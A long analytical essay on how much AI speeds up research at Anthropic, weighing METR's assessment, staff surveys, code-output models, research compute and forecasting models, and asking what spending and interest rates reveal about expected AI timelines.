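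Anthropic's surveys have other weaknesses. In February, it reported its researchers' median estimate of their uplift from Claude Opus 4.6, which was 2, but a few months later it reported the average estimate for Mythos Preview, which was 4. People who use AI most may be overrepresented among the respondents. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

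It is also unclear what respondents meant by their answers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, Ryan Greenblatt separates several quantities that people call productivity uplift:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to get as much done (the sense that Cotra uses)
- how many times more staff the company would need without AI
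- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what fraction of the work AI does

AI can speed up individual tasks much more than it speeds up research overall. Suppose an engineer spends most of a week using AI to make charts and small tools that would have taken two months by hand. That is about eight times as fast, but the engineer would not have bothered with most of this work without AI, so the gain for the company's research might be slight. Likewise, AI writing 90% of a company's code doesn't make its researchers ten times as fast.

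In April, Greenblatt guessed that the uplift was about 1.55 in the first sense, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He wrote that an uplift of 4 would radically shorten his timelines. He had no better data than anyone else outside the company and called the guess low-confidence. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so METR's result is a reason to doubt the low guess as well as the high survey answers.

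### Estimating uplift from code

A less subjective method starts from researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a personal analysis that some colleagues at METR dispute, Kwa (2026) estimated what the figure implies for research as a whole.

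Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up anything else they do. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift is then

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly changes if coding and other research work are better or worse substitutes than this model assumes. If they are poor substitutes, researchers spend the time AI saves them on other work, so AI must have sped up coding by far more than eight times to explain eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough if they are good substitutes, because researchers then spend most of their day coding.

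| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The rows agree partly by coincidence, because the result is not sensitive to substitution when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4. Kwa also modelled the likely case in which AI speeds up routine code much more than high-stakes code and got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

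All these numbers are calculated as if a line of AI-written code were equal to a line written by a person. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to 1.8–2.1. Some of the extra code does little for research. Kwa mentions METR staff who had AI build a visualiser for a project's task list, or redo a whole statistical analysis as a single check. People may also write more code than is useful because it has become fun.

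On the other hand, the calculation counts only AI's effect on coding. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, so the uplift was still rising quickly when Anthropic's data ended.

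### Trials with stronger models

An experiment would be better than any of these estimates, but good experiments have become hard to run. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the trial's data. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would bias the measured speed-up downwards. Lowering pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who signed up. It is also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer has several agents working on different tasks at once.

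METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way round the refusals. In this pilot, everybody had AI, but METR randomly assigned some participants to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to the newer Fable 5. All of them had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) The participants with Fable 5 reached the level that the others achieved in eight hours after about 4.4 hours, which is a speed-up of

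8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This is the improvement of one model over another, so the uplift over working without AI should be larger. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. But making a script run faster is an ideal task for AI, because the model can try one change after another and time each result. The pilot is weak evidence of how much AI helps people choose a research direction, where results take longer to judge.

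None of the estimates from code or experiments comes close to ten. But they are older than METR's assessment or concern weaker models than Anthropic uses internally, so the true uplift in October was probably higher than 2.5. Even so, going from 2.5 to ten would mean quadrupling within a few months, and it is worth looking for an explanation that does not require such a rise.

### The case for research compute

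Tadepalli offers an explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips.

The argument uses Greenblatt's formula for the speed of algorithmic progress:

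progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of what they would otherwise have been, and in this formula research compute means experiments only. A fourfold increase in labour alone gives

4^0.55 ≈ 2.1

times the progress. If the company also doubles its research compute, it gets

4^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 2.9

The company would usually benefit from adding more compute. Once labour has quadrupled, an extra chip contributes about 2.1 times as much to research as before. If the price per chip stays the same, a company that was already spending its money well should keep adding compute until its compute has quadrupled too. Algorithms would then improve four times as fast.

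The table shows how the credit divides for a fourfold increase in labour. The shares use logarithms so that factors that multiply each other can be added.

| Research compute multiplied by | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour's share of the speed-up | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1× | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2.6× | 81% | 19% |
| 2 | 2.9× | 71% | 29% |
| 4 | 4.0× | 55% | 45% |

Tadepalli assumes the full adjustment in the last row and applies its shares to METR's 80%. AI then accounts for 44% of the acceleration (55% of 80%), and research compute accounts for 36%. The remaining 20% is unexplained, as in METR's guess.

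Interviews in METR's assessment give the idea some support. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's essay, one researcher described trying ten ideas at once to see what works, and another said the bottlenecks were ideas and compute, and no longer code. On this view, METR may have foreseen no shortage of experimental compute because Anthropic can add more.

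Tadepalli's conclusion depends heavily on how much compute Anthropic added. A company can get more chips for research by buying them or by diverting them from training and serving customers, and each addition is likely to cost more than the last. If the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, a company whose labour quadruples will increase its research compute only about 1.5-fold, and AI still gets about 80% of the credit. Steeply rising costs are quite plausible, because Anthropic contracts for most of its capacity a year or more ahead and paid high prices for short-term compute this year. Tadepalli replies that AI would get 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment in a whole year, even though allocating chips is one of the most important decisions a leading AI company makes.

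Research compute also has to grow faster than usual to explain an acceleration, because steady growth is already part of the old pace. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of this. The company spent an average of about $1.0 billion a quarter on R&D compute in 2025. If that had grown fourfold a year, as its total compute spending has since 2023, it would have reached about $4.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's total compute bill that quarter was $9.9 billion, on revenue of $17.0 billion. R&D compute spending therefore exceeded the trend only if the compute used to serve customers cost less than about 30 cents per dollar of revenue, half the 2025 figure. If the usual growth was threefold, the limit is about 37 cents. Both limits are within the range of plausible costs, so outsiders can't tell whether growth in research compute sped up. Short-term compute was expensive, so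 the amount of compute grew less than spending did, which counts slightly against Tadepalli.

It is also unclear what METR's 80% includes. If METR counted extra experimental compute among the other causes, the 80% covers only AI labour, and Tadepalli's subtraction removes compute a second time. The subtraction makes sense if METR instead counted everything that followed from AI's help, including chips that Anthropic moved to research because of it. Anthropic redacted the reasoning that would show which METR did.

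### How much uplift the acceleration needs

The size of AI's share determines how much uplift is needed to explain METR's result. Greenblatt assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third, which gives

overall pace = 2/3 × pace of algorithms + 1/3

An uplift of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt believes that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. Anthropic said in April that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40 if that uplift was the 4 from its survey. Greenblatt found this hard to believe, and the outside models require much less uplift.

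Lifland and colleagues attribute 80% of the acceleration METR reports to AI. Progress is 1.9 times as fast, so AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. The table shows the results of applying Greenblatt's two formulas to this and other estimates, again without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Reading of the evidence | Overall pace due to AI labour | Researcher uplift needed |
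|---|---|---|
| Pace doubled, all due to AI | 2.0× | 5.3× |
| METR's 1.9, with 80% due to AI | 1.7× | 3.8× |
| METR's 1.9, with Tadepalli's 44% | 1.4× | 2.3× |
| All developers' 1.4, with 80% due to AI | 1.3× | 2.0× |

The last two rows are consistent with Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the middle of the year. The row with METR's own guess needs an uplift of nearly 4, which is plausible for October because code output had been rising quickly. An uplift of ten is needed only if AI deserves nearly all the credit, labour has a fairly low weight, or ideas have become much harder to find. Cotra could still be right, since the allowance for harder ideas might be large, but the public evidence doesn't require a figure that high.

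### Money's share of the credit

METR's 80% figure is AI's share of the acceleration. AI's share of all current progress is much smaller. If models now improve at 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace still accounts for 1 of the 1.9. The table's breakdown of the total assumes that the contributions are additive.

| Source of Anthropic's current progress | METR's guess | Tadepalli's split |
|---|---|---|
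| The old pace | 53% | 53% |
| AI labour | 38% | 21% |
| Extra research compute | – | 17% |
| Other or unexplained causes | 9% | 9% |

The old pace depended on steady growth in training runs, experiments and staff, all of which Anthropic has to pay for. So even on METR's figures, more than half of the company's progress still depends on inputs that take money to grow. This is compatible with the view that spending alone doesn't guarantee rapid progress, because AI labour now seems to be a large additional cause. It fits less well with the view that AI progress would slow in proportion to spending. Anthropic's models began improving faster without faster growth in training compute, and better AI labour could make up for part of any slowdown in chip purchases.

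AI labour's contribution to research growth depends on how quickly uplift grows. Kwa calculates that tripling research compute, roughly its current yearly growth, increases total research input about 1.6-fold. With Greenblatt's weights, researcher uplift would have to rise about 2.5-fold a year to add as much. If the surveys are right, uplift has recently risen much faster, from 2 in February to about 12 in the autumn. If it instead doubled over the year, from about 1.5 to 3, AI labour contributed less to research growth than new chips did.

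The dispute also affects what METR's result implies about compute bottlenecks. Davidson argues that extra labour has already doubled the speed of progress without compute running short, which would rule out the strictest version of the view that experiments limit research. He thinks compute could still become a limit later and has changed his mind only slightly on this point. But even that slight change assumes that extra labour caused the speed-up. If Anthropic gave its researchers several times as much compute as they would otherwise have had, we can't tell from the past year what they could do without the extra compute.

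Davidson notes that if AI labour did not cause the acceleration, each unit of research must be yielding more than people thought, as happened when reinforcement learning began to produce results. Those higher returns would also strengthen the loop once AI does take over more of the work. Tadepalli's explanation avoids part of this conclusion, because extra compute also counts as an increase in research effort. Tadepalli adds that if so much of the acceleration depends on experimental compute, regulators could slow AI by limiting the chips that companies use for research, even after AI has taken over much of the researchers' work.

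## Turning spending into forecasts, and reading forecasts from spending

Forecasting when research will be automated requires combining all these steps into one calculation. Its inputs are planned spending, the distance to the goal, and how much AI will help along the way. Forecasters know much less about the last two than about spending.

### From a budget to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed public attempt at such a calculation. It starts by projecting the leading AI company's compute and staff. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines how well AI can code and how good its research taste is, meaning its skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. As AI improves at both, the company gets more research done, so software efficiency grows faster and effective compute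 rises again. The forecasters run this loop many times with different assumptions and get a range of dates for each milestone.

Only some of the assumptions come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began showing capability on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its conversion, every tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and better software currently adds a constant number each year. The August settings start from 161 points and a growth rate of 15 points a year.

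A simplified version shows how a change in spending shifts a forecast date. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude is worth about 12.8 points. Suppose also that automated research is 30 points away.

| Scenario | Training compute per year | Algorithms per year | Points per year | Years to gain 30 points |
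|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5× | 3× | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Spending levels off | 1.5× | 3× | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Spending levels off and research slows too | 1.5× | 1.7× | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 5× | 9× | 21.1 | 1.4 |
| Spending levels off, but AI doubles the pace | 1.5× | 9× | 14.4 | 2.1 |

In this table, an end to spending growth delays automated research by one and a half to four years, unless AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which would almost eliminate the delay. The guessed distance to automated research matters just as much, since every figure in the last column doubles if that distance is 60 points. A forecaster could therefore predict spending perfectly and still be wrong about the date by years.

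Spending can matter again after AI has taken over the research. The model's forecast then depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution takes more or less time than the one before. In the December 2025 version, each doubling took about 20% longer than the last in the median case if only research taste was improving, though doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, any number of doublings fits into 20 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years. In the slower case, a company needs more chips to keep up the pace even after AI has replaced all its human researchers.

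### What moved the dates in 2026

The project's forecasts shortened three times during the year.

| Forecast | Main evidence | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | time horizons | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April | time horizons | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August | coding uplift, revenue, time horizons | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
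| November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

In April, the AI Futures Project adopted METR's enlarged task suite and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one. If the horizon grows exponentially from one hour, reaching three working years (6,000 hours) would take 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace. Reaching one working year would take 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new pace. The two changes together would bring the Automated Coder's date forward by about two years, without any change in expected spending.

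The shape of the curve matters even more. Kokotajlo had assumed that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. In the December version, replacing that assumption with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

This sensitivity was one reason to look for other evidence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two anchors. The one they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A tool that makes no difference has an uplift of 1, so they extrapolate the part above 1. In the simplest version, that part doubles at a constant rate:

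time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time of the excess above 1 at five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The required uplift is easier to guess than a required time horizon, but the current uplift is still very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's trial with developers, as something like a lower bound, and the same formula gives 44 months from there. It gives 13 months if Anthropic's staff were right in April that their uplift was already 4.

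The revenue anchor uses revenue to measure AI capability. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index. The forecasters extrapolate this trend to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. This approach has some appeal because customers pay for useful work, and revenue is harder to game than a benchmark score. But the forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company devotes to customers. They assumed that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

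Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but one person chose the parameters for all of them, and forecasters who share an outlook disagreed widely about the result. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070 and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

The project cut its median dates by about two years, but spending had little to do with it. Analysts sharply raised their forecasts of 2026 capex during the year, but Halstead said in August that nobody had updated the model's input series since December. He added that he had become more bullish about capex in the meantime.

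### The November update

Lifland and colleagues were surprised by the 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up they infer from METR's assessment. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They tried several ways of using this surprise to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
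|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

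The simulations that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May give later dates than the last row, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in them. The forecasters all concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Cotra also found that a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year.

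The last method in the table selects the simulations that match METR's estimate, so its result depends heavily on a single measurement. It treats that estimate as nearly certain, but METR said that an overall acceleration of 1.3 would not surprise it. Suppose METR's report was five times as likely with a real 1.7-fold speed-up as without one. A forecaster who began at 4% should then end at about 17%. If the report was ten times as likely, the forecaster should end at 29%. Those numbers are too low if the original 4% came from a badly built model, which the forecasters now partly suspect. Still, a surprising measurement should make them doubt the measurement as well as the model.

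Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds the reported uplift implausibly high, even apart from the question of experimental compute. With Greenblatt's weights, an AI that made researchers seven times as fast would be worth as much as 91% of Anthropic's experimental compute. The faster labour multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9, and cutting compute to 9% divides it by about the same amount. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would give up that much compute to keep the AI.

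OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this sort. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies that frontier AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast as they were with GPT-5.2. Because GPT-5.2 is itself an older AI model, the uplift over working with no AI must be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to support the highest reports from Anthropic.

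Tadepalli also separates the two milestones in the November forecast. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings are little help in predicting whether an AI that excels at such research would soon match experts at everything else, where useful data might be slow to collect. On this point, the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher is better supported than the one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

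Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A forecast for 2027 depends less on future budgets than one for 2032 does, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build and companies have already started most of the large ones that will open next year. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculated for month-long tasks would change Lifland's long August range substantially but barely affect the November forecast. If research has not been automated by the end of 2027, forecasts will depend more on future spending.

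### Older models and their budgets

Early forecasts relied more on compute. In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the human brain and when a developer could afford it. The report's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2050.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years. Bengio and colleagues put a recent frontier run at about $500 million, so the 2025 assumption was, if anything, too high. But spending has grown 3.5-fold a year, much faster than Cotra assumed it would after 2025. Cotra was furthest off on algorithms, expecting the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. At that rate, training becomes about four times as efficient after five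 years, compared with 243 times at a threefold yearly gain.

Davidson's 2023 model still used the brain as a reference point, but added feedback. It split AI research into many tasks and calculated how automating some of them would speed up the rest. Its original forecast for artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do almost everything, was 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms then both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and the same model with updated inputs gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Spending and algorithmic progress therefore both contributed to the error in the original forecast.

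It is too early to check the forecast dates themselves. So far, we can only compare the inputs and the models' early predictions with what has happened.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually large number of checkable predictions. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were later.

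Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on average, though individual results were very different. By July 2026 newer data had raised the average to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70–90%.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
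| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Compute growth | – | mostly on pace |
| Largest training run, late 2025 | 10^27 operations | probably none larger than GPT-4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (a coding benchmark), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | – | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | – | behind |

The two figures for time horizons differ because the original graph contained an error. Progress was slower than the line in that graph but almost exactly matched the trajectory from the underlying model.

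The coding benchmark prediction is also hard to grade fairly. It required scores to rise 13 points from 72%, and they rose only 2.5. Yet *Checking in on AI-2027* counts the prediction as remarkably close, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. Published scores for the same model vary with how many attempts it gets, and a month or two makes a large difference because the field moves so fast.

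Revenue and total compute came out close to the forecast or above it, but the largest training run was smaller than predicted. Going by Epoch AI's middle estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 183 million chip-hours, or roughly 2.6 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. That is a quarter of the predicted size. As far as outsiders can tell, companies bought the chips but did not use them for one much larger run.

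AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the leading company would shift compute from pretraining and serving customers to experiments, synthetic training data and later stages of training. In the forecast, experiments use 35% of the company's compute by late 2027. Serving customers uses a much smaller share than at OpenAI, which spent about half its compute budget on customers in 2025. So far, the share used to serve customers has risen instead. A forecaster who correctly predicted the leading company's total compute could therefore still have overestimated how much would go to research.

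### Forecasts that were too slow

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, but most other forecasts were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were the least accurate. AI experts came closer. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks it would have been reasonable to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

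Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but they were still much too low on benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026. AI passed that in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

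Revenue also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest company in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies at the end of the year may have been too high.

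Many of these questions favour AI because they concern mathematics and programming, where it has progressed fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Forecasters also sometimes overestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the companies' revenue by about half.

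### Errors about spending and errors about its effect

Most of these errors concern what compute would achieve rather than how much of it companies would buy. In the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's grows 3.4-fold. In 2025, the world total roughly tripled and OpenAI's compute quadrupled. If the rest of the reasoning was right, the extra compute should have made AI progress faster than in the scenario, but by most measures it was slower.

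Todd's forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction, for a similar reason. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd forecast a pace about halfway between the old and the new. The new pace continued. It came with reasoning models, and nobody could have predicted it from a budget. Todd also did not appreciate that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

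When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved about five years later. Two of those years came from lowering its estimate of how much early AI tools speed up research, partly to correct the old model's failure to properly account for ideas getting harder to find. Another year came from updated parameters, mostly about time horizons, and another from including experimental compute as an input. Only one year came from expecting slower growth in compute and staff. Within 11 months, the project had reversed most of the five-year delay, mainly because AI seemed to be speeding up research after all.

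Forecasts of spending have been more accurate than forecasts of capability, partly because companies announce budgets a year ahead and sign contracts that last several years. The exception is 2026, when analysts underestimated capex by a wide margin. Many of the chips and buildings this money is paying for are not yet in use, so the error can't explain much of this year's surprise in capability, but it could lead forecasters to underestimate capabilities in 2028.

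### What the spending says about investors

People also infer companies' forecasts from their spending. Some argue that if companies expected AI to transform the economy within a few years, they would spend far more than they do, so perhaps they do not expect it. Others see the record budgets as proof that insiders know something outsiders don't.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, formalizes the first argument. Like Davidson's model, it converts investment into effective compute, and effective compute into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. GATE also calculates the optimal level of investment. A hypothetical planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and knows how valuable AI will be once it can do more of the work. With the default settings, full automation arrives in about 2034, and the planner invests many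 times what companies spend today. It does so because human labour earns roughly half of all income, so a machine that could replace much of that labour would repay very large investments.

Such a planner, however, collects all the benefits of AI, while a company collects only some of them. Suppose that $730 billion, one year's capex at the four largest American spenders, could produce AI that raised world output, now about $110 trillion a year, by 10% for five years. The gain would be $55 trillion, so a planner should pay if the chance of success is above 1.3%. Companies that together could keep a tenth of the gain should want a chance of at least 13%. They also earn ordinary cloud revenue from the same chips, which might justify most of the spending without any breakthrough. Today's budgets are therefore compatible with almost any belief about automated research. The gap between GATE's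 optimum and actual spending could mean that investors are too cautious or that full automation needs far more compute than GATE assumes.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data centre" was likely within a few years. Yet Anthropic was not buying compute as if this were certain, because it has to order capacity a year or more ahead and pay for it out of future revenue. That revenue may come late, since customers take time to adopt even very capable AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year, to around $10 billion at the start of 2026, and two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion. If it grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, and a company that had ordered compute for $1 trillion would be bankrupt.

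This explains why a small firm with strong beliefs might still buy cautiously, but the firm does not have to bear the risk alone. If outside investors shared its beliefs, they could buy shares in the firm and spread the risk over large portfolios, so that a late payoff would hurt them without ruining anyone. A limit on borrowing and share sales therefore reflects the beliefs of lenders and shareholders, even if it reveals little about Amodei's.

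Events since February fit the explanation fairly well. Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion in September, slightly ahead of the tenfold pace, which would have taken it from $10 billion at the start of the year to about $56 billion. The company had ordered too little compute and had to buy more at short notice and at a higher price. It has also signed much larger contracts, with plans to spend as much as $567 billion. Its purchases seem to have followed its revenue more closely than its opinions about AI, which had been bullish all along.

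### What interest rates say

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look for expectations in the bond market, where far more people have money at stake. Their paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* grew out of an essay from January 2023. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Both groups would want to spend today, so borrowers would have to offer them a higher rate. In a standard formula,

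real interest rate = ρ + θ × g + δ

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The factor θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Very good and very bad outcomes from AI therefore push the rate the same way. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. American ten-year real rates were below 2% when the essay appeared, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades.

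The size of the effect depends on how sure investors are that growth will speed up. Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1, there is no risk of extinction, and consumption normally grows by 2% a year but might grow by 20% a year from the fifth year on.

| Chance of fast growth from year five | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

If bond investors were nearly certain of transformative AI, interest rates would be unmistakably higher. A 10% chance would add only 0.6 percentage points, which a change in inflation risk or government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently agree that transformative AI is coming, but poor evidence against a minority of them expecting it or investors generally giving it a modest probability.

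A deeper objection is that AI might make people save more. The formula assumes everyone shares in the growth, but a worker who expects AI to take over most jobs, and most income to go to the owners of capital, has a strong reason to buy capital now. If enough people thought this way, belief in powerful AI would push interest rates down, and low rates would not show that the belief was absent. Conversely, as the largest companies come to need hundreds of billions of dollars of outside money a year for capex, their borrowing can raise rates even if lenders expect only a profitable cloud business.

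Even a correct reading of the bond market would show only what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely on market forecasts being accurate, reasoning that anyone who knew better could profit by betting against low rates. That bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, which might take years, and it is useless to someone who expects extinction. Informed people may therefore do little to correct the price. Professional forecasters, AI experts and company analysts have mostly underestimated AI over the past two years, and bond investors draw on much of the same information.
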